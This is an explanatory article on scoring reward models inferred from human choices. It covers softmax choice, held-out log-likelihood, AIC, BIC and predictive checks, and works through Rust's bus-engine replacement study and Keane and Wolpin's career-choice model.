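# Held-out likelihood and posterior predictive checks for reward models fitted to human behavior

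## Fitting a reward to behavior and scoring the fit

A reward model of human behavior is a function that assigns higher numbers to situations or actions that a person values more. Researchers estimate this function from records of what people did, such as the routes drivers took or the gambles volunteers picked. The reward is usually a weighted sum of measurable reward features, such as travel time or cost, and researchers estimate the weights. Because nobody can observe a reward directly, the estimate always depends on a rationality model as well, which is an assumed rule that turns what people want into probabilities of actions. For example, the rule might be that people choose well with some noise, or that they look only two steps ahead, which makes them bounded planners.

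Economists have fitted rewards to behavior since the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice, and computer scientists have done so since around 2000, under the name inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Economists mostly want to forecast how people would respond to a policy with little precedent. Gillingham and colleagues, for example, estimated what Danes want from cars under Denmark's very high car taxes, then computed what would happen under lower ones. Computer scientists mostly want a reward they can use to train a robot or a self-driving car. A direct behavior model, which predicts actions from situations without any reward, serves both purposes less well because it provides little basis for predicting actions once circumstances change.

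Researchers have no true reward to compare the fitted one against, so they evaluate the model on behavior. They measure how well it predicts choices they left out of the fitting, and check whether data simulated from it look like the real data.

### A driver and a fuel tank

Suppose a driver decides each morning whether to stop for fuel on the way to work. The *state* is whether the tank is full, low or empty. The driver has a choice only when the tank is low, and the two *actions* are to stop or drive on. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each state the next morning. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the tank is so small that a full tank is always low the next morning. Stopping with a low tank makes it full again, while driving on leaves it empty the next morning half the time and still low the other half. The *reward* is 0 for driving, −1 for a stop, and −5 for a morning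 with an empty tank, when the driver waits for a breakdown truck to fill it.

The *discount factor*, β, is the weight the driver gives to tomorrow's reward relative to today's. At β = 0 the driver does not plan, so a stop is a pure loss. At β = 0.9 the prospect of needing a breakdown truck later weighs heavily in the decision to stop.

Q(s,a) is the total value of taking action a in state s, meaning the reward now plus the discounted value of everything after it. A perfect planner always takes the action with the highest Q. Rawat and Rust explain that assuming people plan perfectly is useless for fitting, because it makes behavior a fixed function of the state. Real people in the same recorded state do different things, and the model assigns probability zero to any choice it doesn't predict.

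### Softmax choice and the soft Bellman equation

The usual repair is softmax choice, also called Boltzmann rationality or multinomial logit:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\{\lambda\,Q(s,a)\}}{\sum_{a'}\exp\{\lambda\,Q(s,a')\}}$$

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and λ is the rationality coefficient (often β in papers on reward learning). At λ = 0 the person chooses at random. As λ grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1.

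When choices have consequences, Q has to allow for the fact that tomorrow's choices will be noisy too. The soft Bellman equation does so:

$$V(s)=\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\sum_{a}\exp\{\lambda\,Q(s,a)\},\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

V(s) is the value of being in state s before choosing an action. In the ordinary Bellman equation, V is the largest Q, and the log-of-a-sum is a smoothed version of that maximum. The equations for V and Q depend on each other, but small problems are easy to solve by starting with a guess for V, computing Q from it, recomputing V from Q, and repeating. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most β.

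For the driver with β = 0.9 and λ = 1, the iteration converges to Q = −4.21 for stopping with a low tank and Q = −5.47 for driving on. Softmax then gives a 78% chance of stopping. With β = 0 and the same reward, the Q-values are −1 and 0, and the chance of stopping is 27%.

Economists derive these equations by assuming that each action carries an extra reward, called a shock, that the driver knows about but the record omits, such as a queue at the pump or a meeting at nine. The driver always takes the best action, taking the shocks into account, but looks random to an observer who can't see them. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the probability that a given action is best is exactly the softmax formula. The average value of the best action is then the smoothed maximum in the soft Bellman equation, up to a constant that doesn't affect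 any choice. Independence fails if, for example, the driver has a nine o'clock meeting every Monday. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that both the Gumbel shape and independence are restrictive assumptions, and that their appeal is largely computational.

Inverse reinforcement learning derives softmax choice from the principle of maximum entropy. The method sums the features along the recorded trajectories, such as the numbers of stops and breakdowns, with later ones discounted. Many decision rules would produce the same totals, and the principle selects the most random of them because it requires the fewest assumptions beyond the data. Gleave and Toyer (2022) work through the algebra in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Each feature total is a constraint on the decision rule, each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier, and the multipliers serve as reward weights.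 The solution is softmax choice with values from the soft Bellman equation.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the model with private shocks and the model with an entropy term are the same statistical model. If the shocks have mean zero and their scale matches the weight on entropy, the same reward and discount factor give the same Q, choice probabilities and distribution over trajectories. So no number of recorded mornings could show whether the driver who passed the pump had a private reason or was just being erratic. This hardly matters for prediction, but it matters more for interpreting the reward, because an odd choice was right for the driver if it came from a private reason and may not have been if the driver was erratic.

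*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives softmax another way, for a person who settles for an option that is good enough on average. Softmax models can also differ in how they assume the person plans. Rawat and Rust note that an early Bayesian method for inverse reinforcement learning applied softmax to the ordinary Q, which uses a hard maximum, so the person in that model makes errors now but plans as if they will make none later.

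Doubling every reward and halving λ leaves every choice probability in the formula unchanged, so behavior determines only the product of the two. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) follows standard practice in fixing the noise scale at 1 and measuring rewards in those units. To estimate λ separately, researchers need a task whose reward they already know, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains.

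### The likelihood of a set of trajectories

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. Its probability under a model is the probability of the first state, times the probability of each action given its state, times the probability of each transition. Take logarithms and the product becomes a sum, in which the actions and the transitions sit in separate terms. Now compare two models of the driver that use the same transition probabilities. The transition terms are identical in both and cancel when one subtracts. What remains is a product of action probabilities over all trajectories i and times t:

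$$L=\prod_{i}\prod_{t}\pi(a_{it}\mid s_{it})$$

Gleave and Toyer make the same point about fitting, where the transition terms don't depend on the reward weights. The transitions still affect π through Q, and their terms cancel only if the models share the same transitions. If researchers estimate transitions along with the reward and get different estimates for each model, one model may have a higher full likelihood because it predicts the fuel gauge better, even if it predicts the driver's actions no better. Scoring only the actions avoids this problem.

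Fitting by maximum likelihood then means searching over reward weights and solving a planning problem for each set tried. The computer solves the soft Bellman equation for the current weights, computes L from the resulting action probabilities, and adjusts the weights to increase L. If the reward is linear in its features, the gradient of log L is the feature totals in the data minus the expected totals under the model, so the search stops when the two match.

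### Held-out log-likelihood

A model scored on the same choices it was fitted to looks better than it is, because its weights partly fit accidents in those choices. The simplest remedy is to set some choices aside, fit the model to the rest, and average the log probability it assigns to the held-out choices. This average is the held-out log-likelihood. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

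Suppose that on five held-out mornings with a low tank, the driver stopped four times and drove on once. A fitted planner (β = 0.9) assigns stopping a probability of 78%, and a fitted non-planner (β = 0) assigns it 27%.

| Morning | Choice | Log probability, planner | Log probability, non-planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stop | −0.25 | −1.31 |
| 2 | stop | −0.25 | −1.31 |
| 3 | drive on | −1.51 | −0.31 |
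| 4 | stop | −0.25 | −1.31 |
| 5 | stop | −0.25 | −1.31 |
| Average | | −0.50 | −1.11 |

The planner's total score is higher by 3.04, so these five choices are about 21 times as probable under the planner as under the non-planner (e to the power 3.04). A fair coin would score −0.69 per choice, which is better than the non-planner's score. Five choices are far too few to decide between the models. If the driver had stopped on two mornings instead of four, the non-planner would have scored higher, at −0.71 per choice against −1.01 for the planner.

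The score also penalizes overconfidence, which a count of correct guesses does not. A model that gave stopping a 99% probability would guess right on four mornings out of five, the same as the planner, but its average score would be −0.93 because it gave the third morning's choice a probability of 1%.

What does an average of −0.50 mean? By itself, very little. Let P be the true probabilities of the person's choices in some state and Q̂ the model's. (The hat keeps it apart from the value Q.) The expected score is

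$$\sum_a P(a)\log \hat Q(a)=\underbrace{\sum_a P(a)\log P(a)}_{-\text{entropy of }P}\;-\;\underbrace{\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{\hat Q(a)}}_{\text{KL divergence from }P\text{ to }\hat Q}$$

which one can check by splitting the last logarithm. The entropy measures how unpredictable the person is, and no model can do anything about it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities lie from the true ones. It is zero when they coincide and positive otherwise. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, show that every scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities splits in this way, into an entropy and a divergence.

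If the driver's true chance of stopping is 80%, the entropy is 0.500 and the best possible score is −0.500. The planner's divergence is 0.001 and the non-planner's is 0.610, so nearly all of the planner's −0.50 comes from the driver's unpredictability. For a driver who stops 99% of the time, the best possible score would be −0.056, and a score of −0.50 would be poor. Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels the entropy and leaves the difference in their divergences. Score differences are therefore meaningful on their own, while a raw score is meaningful only if someone has estimated the entropy from how consistently people repeat their own choices, which gives a noise ceiling.

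The entropy term cancels only when the models are scored on the same choices with the same recorded states. If one team records whether the driver was running late and another does not, their scores contain different entropy terms.

A smaller caveat is that different honest scoring rules can rank two imperfect models differently, even with unlimited data (Waghmare and Ziegel). All such rules rank the true model best, but every candidate model of human behavior is imperfect, so choosing the logarithmic score can affect the ranking. Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013) report in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* that the logarithmic score is essentially the only honest rule that depends solely on the probability given to what happened.

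### AIC, BIC and posterior predictive checks

Holding data out costs data, and repeating the split many times costs computation. Information criteria use all the choices for fitting and then charge the model for its flexibility. Let ℓ be the maximized log-likelihood, d the number of fitted parameters and N the number of observations. *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of model selection and uncertainty in equation discovery, gives the two standard ones:

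$$\text{AIC}=-2\ell+2d,\qquad \text{BIC}=-2\ell+d\log N$$

Lower values of AIC and BIC are better. Suppose adding a second reward feature, such as the price of fuel, raises the log-likelihood of 1,000 choices by 2.5. The better fit lowers both criteria by 5, but the penalty for the extra parameter raises AIC by 2 and BIC by 6.9. The feature is therefore worth including by AIC but not by BIC. BIC has a larger penalty per parameter than AIC whenever there are at least eight observations.

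Neither AIC nor BIC is wrong here, because they measure different things. AIC estimates how well the fitted model would predict new data from the same source. BIC is used to find the candidate that the data make most credible. It approximates the probability of the data under each model, averaged over the parameter values that were plausible beforehand and expressed on the same −2 log scale as AIC. *A Variant of AIC based on the Bayesian Marginal Likelihood* (2015) sets out the derivation. BIC's guarantee of finding the true model in the long run assumes that this model is among the candidates. In an example from *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), with data drawn from a mixture of four components, BIC selects four and AIC selects five. WAIC, a Bayesian relative of AIC, also estimates how well a model would predict new data.

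Learning what people value is closer to BIC's goal of identifying the true model, and good predictions can be misleading for that purpose. Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, warn that the best predictor may have beaten close competitors by chance, which is acceptable for forecasting but can lead to wrong interpretations. They also simulated time series in which each value depended on the previous ten, and fitted models with up to fifteen lags. The ten-lag model predicted best with 2,000 or more points, but not with 100 or 500, because estimating so many coefficients added too much noise. By the same logic, a correct reward with many features can predict held-out choices worse than a wrong reward with few features when the data set is small.

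These scores only rank models, and the top-ranked model may still describe the person badly. A posterior predictive check draws parameter values from their posterior distribution, simulates a data set from each draw, and compares the simulated data with the real data on a discrepancy statistic. This could be the longest run of mornings on which the driver passed the pump with a low tank. If the statistic's value in the real data lies far outside its simulated values, the model fails to capture that aspect of the behavior, even if its average score is high.

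### One score for two assumptions

Held-out likelihood, AIC, BIC and the predictive check depend on a model only through the probabilities it gives to actions, apart from a count of its parameters or a prior on them. Those probabilities depend jointly on the reward, the discount factor, the rationality coefficient and the assumed beliefs, so a good score supports the combination without showing how much credit each part deserves.

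The driver example is an extreme case of this problem. The planner stops 78% of the time, even though stopping has a reward of −1, because an empty tank is worse. A driver who considers only the current morning (β = 0) and gets a reward of +1.27 from stopping would also stop 78% of the time under softmax. The driver has a choice only when the tank is low, so the two models assign the same probability to every possible record. They are observationally equivalent, and no amount of held-out data can distinguish them.

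The planner and the coffee lover behave differently only when the world changes. If the breakdown truck is free and instant, an empty tank has no penalty, and the planner's chance of stopping drops to 27% while the coffee lover's stays at 78%.

Errors in the rationality model also cause errors in the inferred reward. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that setting the rationality coefficient too high distorts the reward more than setting it too low. This makes sense because a high coefficient treats choices as nearly perfect, so the fitted reward has to account for mistakes as if they were preferences.

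Researchers can break such ties with assumptions from outside the data, either by fixing the discount factor in advance or by assuming the reward of one action in each state. In the driver example, setting β = 0.9 would rule out the coffee lover, and so would setting the penalty at exactly 1 for a stop and 5 for an empty tank. The estimated reward then depends on the assumption being right. Rawat and Rust warn that if the reward assumed for the chosen action is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though the model reproduces the observed behavior perfectly.

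## Bus engine replacement: when a planner and a non-planner fit equally well

Harold Zurcher, head of maintenance at the Madison Metropolitan Bus Company in Wisconsin, faced a larger version of the problem of the driver with the fuel tank. Every month he had to decide, for each bus, whether to keep the engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, the economist John Rust (1987) used the company's records to infer what Zurcher thought an aging engine cost to run. Rust fitted one model in which Zurcher plans far ahead and another in which he considers only the current month. The planning model fits better with a simple cost curve, but the two fit equally well with a flexible one, so the records alone can't show whether Zurcher was planning.

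### The records and the choice

Zurcher gave Rust monthly odometer readings and a maintenance diary for 162 buses, covering December 1974 to May 1985. Rust fitted his model to the 104 newest buses, which the company had bought in four groups. Their records cover 8,156 bus-months, and Zurcher kept the engine in more than 99% of them. There were only 60 engine replacements, with 27 in groups 1 to 3 and 33 in group 4 (37 buses bought in 1975).

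The state in Rust's model is the mileage since the last replacement, divided into 90 bands of 5,000 miles. Keeping an engine in band x for a month has a reward of −c(x), where c(x) covers maintenance, fuel, insurance and the goodwill the company loses when a bus breaks down. Replacing the engine has a reward of −RC, where RC is the replacement cost, and returns the mileage to zero. The choice depends only on how the running cost changes with mileage, so Rust set c(0) to zero.

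A perfect planner who looked only at mileage would replace every engine at the same mileage, but Zurcher replaced those in group 4 anywhere between 121,300 and 387,300 miles. Rust therefore used softmax choice with the rationality coefficient fixed at 1. The Gumbel shocks behind the softmax stand for things like a driver's report that a bus was running smoothly or a shortage of free service bays. In *A test of the extreme value type I assumption*, Larsen, Oswald and colleagues (2012) later tested whether the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, also called extreme value type I, and could not reject it in most versions of the model.

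Rust did not know how running costs rise with mileage, so he tried several curves: a straight line, a square root, a quadratic, a cubic, and a hyperbola that rises steeply near 450,000 miles. He also fitted an unrestricted model with a separate cost for each mileage band.

### The nested fixed point algorithm

Rust fitted the costs with the maximum-likelihood search described earlier, in these steps:

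1. Estimate the mileage transitions from the odometer readings alone. In a given month a bus stays in its band 35% of the time, moves up one band 64% of the time and moves up two bands about 1% of the time.
2. Fix the discount factor, and pick trial values for RC and the coefficients of the cost curve.
3. Solve the soft Bellman equation for the values of keeping and replacing in all 90 bands. The solution is a *fixed point*, meaning a set of values that the equation returns unchanged.
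4. Compute the likelihood of Zurcher's actual choices, adjust the trial values to raise it, and return to step 3 until no adjustment helps.

Rust then re-estimated the costs and the mileage transitions together, which hardly changed the results.

Step 3 takes the most computation. Rust's planner has a monthly discount factor of 0.9999, equivalent to an interest rate of about 0.1% a year. Simple repetition may remove only 0.01% of the error per round, so each additional correct digit could take about 23,000 rounds. Rust instead used a version of Newton's method, which needed two rounds and about a minute on an IBM PC. The non-planner has a discount factor of 0, so there is no planning problem to solve.

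Rust tried to estimate the discount factor along with the other parameters but could not determine its value. Zurcher keeps engines longer if the replacement cost is higher or the discount factor is lower, so the two are hard to estimate separately. Changing the discount factor from 0.9999 to 0.98 or 0.999999 made a negligible difference to the fit.

### A planner's lead that depends on the cost curve

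The table gives Rust's log-likelihoods for Zurcher's choices in all four groups combined, with AIC and BIC computed from them. The parameters are RC and the cost coefficients. In each pair of numbers, the planner's value comes first.

| Cost curve | Parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | 2 | −305.605 / −325.700 | 615.2 / 655.4 | 629.2 / 669.4 |
| Linear | 2 | −300.250 / −306.641 | 604.5 / 617.3 | 618.5 / 631.3 |
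| Square root | 2 | −299.314 / −302.703 | 602.6 / 609.4 | 616.6 / 623.4 |
| Quadratic | 3 | −297.939 / −299.328 | 601.9 / 604.7 | 622.9 / 625.7 |
| Cubic | 4 | −296.515 / −296.411 | 601.0 / 600.8 | 629.1 / 628.8 |
| Unrestricted | 90 | −261.641 / −261.641 | 703.3 / 703.3 | 1,333.9 / 1,333.9 |

For comparison, a model that gave every engine the same 0.74% chance of replacement each month would score −354.5. The linear planner improves on that by 54 log units and the linear non-planner by 48.

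The planner fits better by 20.1 log units with the hyperbolic curve, 6.4 with the linear one, 3.4 with the square root and 1.4 with the quadratic. The non-planner fits better by 0.1 with the cubic, and the two tie exactly with unrestricted costs.

A non-planner's log odds of replacing an engine are c(x) − RC, so they have the same shape as the cost curve and rise linearly if costs do. Zurcher's log odds seem to have risen more slowly at high mileage. A planner model with linear costs reproduces this slowdown, but a non-planner model needs a cost curve that bends, and the more freely the curve can bend, the more closely the model can match the planner.

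The exact tie at the bottom of the table follows from a little algebra. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, derive an equation for the bus problem that one can rearrange to give the costs. Let P(x) be the probability of replacing an engine in band x, and x′ the band next month. Then

$$c(x)=RC-\log\frac{1-P(x)}{P(x)}-\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}[\log P(x')\mid \text{keep}]-\mathbb{E}[\log P(x')\mid \text{replace}]\Big)$$

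For any replacement rates and any discount factor β, the formula gives a cost curve that reproduces those rates exactly. When the cost curve is unrestricted, all discount factors are therefore observationally equivalent, as in the fuel-tank example.

Abbring and Daljord also show that the planner and the non-planner could be told apart if running costs were known to be equal at two particular mileages. Any difference in Zurcher's replacement rate between those mileages would then have to come from his concern for the future, and its size would identify β. They call this assumption questionable for buses, since it requires a stretch of the cost curve known to be flat. In problems that change over time, observing choices at several dates can sometimes identify β instead, as *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions* (2026) shows.

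### The likelihood ratio test and its power

Rust used the unrestricted model as a benchmark for the simpler curves. The likelihood ratio statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood between a general model and a restricted version of it. If the restrictions are true and the data are plentiful, it follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per restriction. The linear curve has one cost coefficient and the unrestricted model has 90, so there are 89 restrictions and the 5% threshold is about 112. The statistic is 77.2 for the linear planner and 90.0 for the linear non-planner, so the test rejects neither.

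Rust reports that the test could not reject any of his functional forms, but by his own numbers the hyperbolic non-planner is an exception, with a statistic of 128.1 and a p-value of about 0.004.

Passing this test means little, because 60 replacements are very few for 90 bands. Zurcher replaced no engine in the lowest 24 bands, and no bus reached the highest 12. The other 54 bands average about one replacement each, but the chi-square approximation needs several per band. The threshold of 112 is also probably too high, because its degrees of freedom include the empty bands, which add little or nothing to the statistic.

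The test would be weak even if the approximation held. It checks for 89 possible departures from a straight line at once, so random variation can easily hide a single real one. If a model's true defect were as large as the fit gap between the linear planner and the linear non-planner, the 89-restriction test would detect it about a quarter of the time, while a test of the discount factor alone would detect it more than 90% of the time.

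### AIC and BIC disagree about planning

The cubic non-planner has the best AIC in the table, but its lead over the cubic planner is only 0.2, which is negligible. The square-root planner has the best BIC, 6.8 ahead of the best non-planner. BIC differences approximate how much more probable one model makes the data than another, and by that approximation the data are about 30 times more probable under the square-root planner than under the best non-planner.

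Both conclusions are fragile. BIC's penalty grows with the number of observations, here 8,156, and most of those are months in which Zurcher unsurprisingly kept a fairly new engine. If we use the 60 replacements as the number of observations instead, the square-root planner still ranks first, but its BIC lead over the best non-planner, now the cubic one, falls to 2.4.

AIC's ranking changes if we stop pooling the buses. Rust found that costs rise faster on the newer of the two kinds of bus. Fitting the square-root planner separately to groups 1 to 3 and to group 4 takes four parameters, as many as the pooled cubic, and lowers AIC to 599.0, below every value in the table. The best non-planners fitted this way reach 601.4. AIC now favors planning by a small margin because of a decision about grouping that is unrelated to how far ahead Zurcher looked.

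### What the two models imply about costs

In the linear models, the planner's estimated cost slope is 2.63 and the non-planner's is 70.28, in thousandths of a reward unit per 5,000-mile band. The choice between the two models therefore changes the estimated slope by a factor of 27, but it changes the fit by less than 0.001 log units per bus-month.

That last figure makes the models look closer than they are. Over all 8,156 bus-months, the gap adds up to 6.4 log units, which makes Zurcher's actual choices about 600 times as probable under the linear planner. The average per observation is a poor guide here because Zurcher replaced an engine in fewer than one in a hundred bus-months.

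The slopes differ because a non-planner counts only this month's savings from a new engine. Unless a shock favors replacement, he will pay for one only if this month's running costs approach its price, so the fitted running costs have to be enormous. A planner weighs the price against years of savings, so he will replace the engine even when the slope is gentle.

We can put this in dollars because Zurcher also told Rust what replacements cost, which averaged $8,062 in these groups. If RC equals that amount, monthly running costs rise by about $2 for every 5,000 miles in the planner model and by about $78 in the non-planner model. An engine with 300,000 miles would cost $130 a month more to run than a new one according to the planner model, and about $4,650 more according to the non-planner model. Zurcher told Rust that maintenance costs rise very slowly with mileage, and Rust considered the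 non-planner's costs implausible. This comparison with Zurcher's account is better evidence for planning than the likelihoods, and it uses information from outside the records of his choices.

### The myopia test and its replication

Rust also tested the non-planner by comparing the fit at a discount factor of 0 with the fit at 0.9999, using a likelihood ratio test with one restriction and keeping the linear cost curve. The p-value was 0.029 for groups 1 to 3 and 0.053 for group 4. For the pooled buses it was about 0.0004, although Rust's table prints 0.0035, apparently missing a zero. He concluded that the data clearly reject the hypothesis that Zurcher was myopic.

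Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, rebuilt the analysis with new software and got a p-value of 0.078 for group 4, which weakened the case. The final version (Ferrall, 2023) replaced that figure after tracing the discrepancy to how the original program sorted mileage into bands. The program rounded up where it should have rounded down, which caused errors only in months when Zurcher replaced an engine. With the error corrected, the p-values are 0.029, 0.052 and 0.0003, practically the same as Rust's. The correction changed the log-likelihoods much more, but it changed the planner's and the non-planner's by almost the same amount.

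The replication confirms Rust's arithmetic but does not test his assumption that costs rise linearly, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. Rust named the linear and square-root cost curves as his two best specifications. With the square root, the p-value rises to 0.009 for the pooled buses and 0.22 for group 4. With a quadratic, it is 0.10 even for the pooled buses.

### Checking the assumptions and the predictions

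To keep the planning problem small, Rust had to assume that the shocks are *conditionally independent* over time. Once we know a bus's mileage, a worrying engine noise in March must give no information about the shocks in April. Rust admits that this is a strong assumption, since real faults tend to persist.

Rust tested the independence assumption by adding last month's decision as an extra predictor of this month's. If the assumption holds, the coefficient on that predictor should be zero. For the planner, the p-value was 0.15 in group 4, which is not strong evidence against independence, but it was 0.004 in groups 1 to 3 and less than 0.00001 in the pooled buses. Rust suspected that individual buses differed in lasting ways, which would make the shocks to any one bus look correlated over time. If so, part of what the pooled model treats as new randomness each month is a fixed property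 of the bus.

For the non-planner, the test rejected independence in every sample, with statistics of 27.1, 33.2 and 60.3, but these results are almost certainly an artifact. Zurcher replaced 27, 33 and 60 engines in those samples. He never replaced the same bus's engine two months in a row, and the non-planner already gives that event a probability of about 0.07%, so the extra predictor could raise the pooled log-likelihood by only about 0.04. A common shortcut for computing the statistic squares the sum of the model's errors in the months after a replacement, then divides by the sum of the squared errors. For n nearly equal errors of size p, this gives (np)²/(np²) = n, the number of replacements, however small p is.

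Rust also plotted the replacement rates his linear models predict for group 4 against the observed rate in each mileage band. This is similar to a posterior predictive check, but informal and without simulated data sets. The planner's predicted rate rises gently and levels off at about 7% a month by 450,000 miles, while the non-planner's climbs past 20%. The predictions differ clearly at that mileage, but the buses rarely reached it. Beyond 300,000 miles, the observed rate jumps between 0 and 100% depending on what happened to a single bus, and Rust warns against drawing conclusions from it.

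Rust asked Zurcher which curve looked most like his own behavior. Zurcher picked the linear and square-root planners' curves, which flatten out at 7 or 8% after 350,000 miles. Partly for this reason, Rust dropped the cubic curve, whose replacement rate rises sharply at high mileage. He dropped the quadratic because its rate falls after 350,000 miles, which he thought implausible. The likelihood had barely distinguished between these curves. Zurcher's answer is useful evidence about the shape of the replacement rate, but weaker evidence about planning, since a non-planner with a suitable cost curve could produce the same shape.

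The linear planner for group 4 predicts an average mileage at replacement of 287,892, against 257,336 in the data. The gap is 2.7 times the standard error of the observed average, which is about 11,400 miles. Rust notes that the gap is less than half a standard deviation, but that standard deviation measures the spread of individual engines, and an average over 33 engines is much more precise.

The two numbers also measure slightly different things. The prediction describes a fleet that has been running forever, but these buses were new in 1975. The observed average also leaves out engines that Zurcher had not yet replaced when the records ended, including five with more than 310,000 miles on them. A fair check would simulate the same 37 buses from new until May 1985 and compare the simulated replacements with the real ones.

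### Other assumptions, other costs

The inferred costs depend on other assumptions besides the discount factor. In Rust's model, Zurcher is indifferent to risk and to when he learns about an uncertain outcome. Lu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Did Harold Zurcher Have Time-Separable Preferences?*, relaxed both assumptions on the same bus data, still with a fixed discount factor. Letting Zurcher care about timing improved the fit significantly, and the estimates suggest that he preferred to find out later.

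When Lu and colleagues restricted the model so that Zurcher was indifferent to timing, the estimated reward also changed: he appeared more averse to risk, and his maintenance costs were lower. They then considered a hypothetical subsidy that removes the uncertainty about each month's mileage, and computed the guaranteed monthly payment that would leave him equally well off. It was $120 in the richer model and $61.60 in the restricted one. *Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games* (2025) relaxes another part of the rationality model by estimating how often Zurcher considers a replacement, which Rust had fixed at once a month.

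These differences matter most when someone uses the model to predict behavior under new conditions. Rust computed how many engines Zurcher would replace each year at different engine prices. At the actual price of parts for group 4, $4,343, the linear planner and the linear non-planner predict the same number. The non-planner predicts many more replacements than the planner at lower prices and many fewer at higher prices. Engine prices had barely changed in the years Rust studied, so the records only cover prices close to the one where the two predictions match.

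## Young men's career decisions: tables of fit and the case for holding data out

Rust studied one man choosing between two actions, and 60 replacements were too few to test the model in detail. In *The Career Decisions of Young Men* (1997), Michael Keane and Kenneth Wolpin studied 1,373 men choosing among five actions, which gave them enough data to compare predicted and actual choices year by year. Their first model fitted poorly, so they added terms to the reward and got a good fit. It is unclear how much that fit supports the model, because they built it while looking at the data.

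### Five choices and a partly visible reward

The data come from a survey of young Americans that began in 1979. *Structural models for policy-making* (Eisenhauer, Gabler and colleagues, 2021) re-estimates the model on the original data set and describes the data in detail. There are 12,359 yearly observations of white men aged 16 to 26. Each year a man works in a blue-collar or white-collar job, serves in the military, attends school or stays at home. About 86% are in school at 16. By 26, 48% are in blue-collar jobs and 34% are in white-collar jobs.

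The model's state includes a man's age, years of schooling, years of experience in each occupation and last year's choice. He plans up to age 65, so the computer solves the problem backward. The value of each choice at 65 is easy to compute because there is no future to consider. The computer uses those values to solve the problem at 64, and so on down to 16.

The private shocks follow a normal distribution instead of Rust's Gumbel distribution, and a man's shocks for different choices can be correlated within the same year. The choice probabilities then have no softmax formula, so the computer has to approximate them by simulation.

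Keane and Wolpin had a big advantage over Rust because they could see part of the reward. The survey records wages, so the model measures rewards in dollars and has to fit what men earned as well as what they chose. But the survey shows a man's wage only in the occupation he picked. Keane and Wolpin still had to use the model to infer what he would have earned elsewhere and how much he liked school or staying home.

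### Unobserved types

Men with the same schooling and experience may differ in ways the survey doesn't record, such as talent for office work. Keane and Wolpin assumed four types of men, each with its own starting skill or taste for each choice. Nobody observes a man's type, so the likelihood averages over the possibilities:

$$L_i=\sum_{k=1}^{4}\mu_k\prod_t p(a_{it},w_{it}\mid s_{it},k)$$

Here μ_k is the share of type k among men with the same initial schooling, and p is the model's probability of man i's choice a in year t, combined with the probability density of his wage w if he worked. The product over years is inside the sum over types because a man keeps his type for life, so his choices at 17 help predict his choices at 25, even after accounting for his schooling and experience.

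In the re-estimated model of Eisenhauer and colleagues, schooling and occupation differ greatly by type. Men of one type average more than 16 years of schooling and spend about 35 years in white-collar work. Men of another type average 12 years of schooling and divide about 44 working years equally between blue-collar and white-collar jobs.

### From the basic model to the extended one

In the basic model, the reward for working is the wage, which depends on type, schooling and experience. The reward for attending school is a taste term minus tuition, and the reward for staying home is only a taste term. Keane and Wolpin found that this model could not reproduce how strongly men persist in an occupation or how quickly they leave school as they get older.

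The extended model adds rewards and costs that don't show up in wages: a nonmonetary reward for each occupation, a cost of entering an occupation, a cost of returning to school after a break, and a value for diplomas themselves. It also lets wages depend on what the man did the year before, so that skills fade when he doesn't use them. The version Eisenhauer and colleagues estimated has 88 parameters.

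Keane and Wolpin compared predicted and observed choice shares using a chi-square statistic. For N men of a given age, it is

$$\chi^2=N\sum_a\frac{(\text{observed share}_a-\text{predicted share}_a)^2}{\text{predicted share}_a}$$

With five choices, four shares are free to vary, so the 5% threshold for the chi-square statistic is 9.49. The statistics were much smaller for the extended model than for the basic one. Keane and Wolpin concluded that the extended model fits schooling, work, occupations and wages very well. They also reported reasonable forecasts of later work and wages. These forecasts are better evidence than the table because the model was fitted without data from those years.

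### Reading a chi-square table

Comparing these statistics across ages is risky because the sample shrinks, so a low value at age 26 may only mean that few men were left. The sample falls from 1,373 men at age 16 to 256 at age 26, partly because many were still younger than 26 at the last interview. Suppose a model predicts that 44% of men do blue-collar work and 38% do white-collar work at 26, missing both shares by four percentage points and getting everything else right. If we group the other three choices together, the statistic is 2.0, well below the threshold of 6.0 for three categories. With 1,373 men, the same error would give 10.8, and the test would reject the model.

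A bigger problem is that the shares come from the same choices that Keane and Wolpin used to fit the model. In *Model Fit, Validation and Counterfactual Simulations*, a lecture for a 2025 econometrics course, Ransom fits a small example, a softmax model of eight occupations, and finds that the predicted shares are within about 1.1 percentage points of the real ones. He expected an even closer match, since maximum likelihood pushes predicted shares toward observed ones. The shares would have matched exactly if his model had included a constant for each occupation, however badly it described the effects of wages or education.

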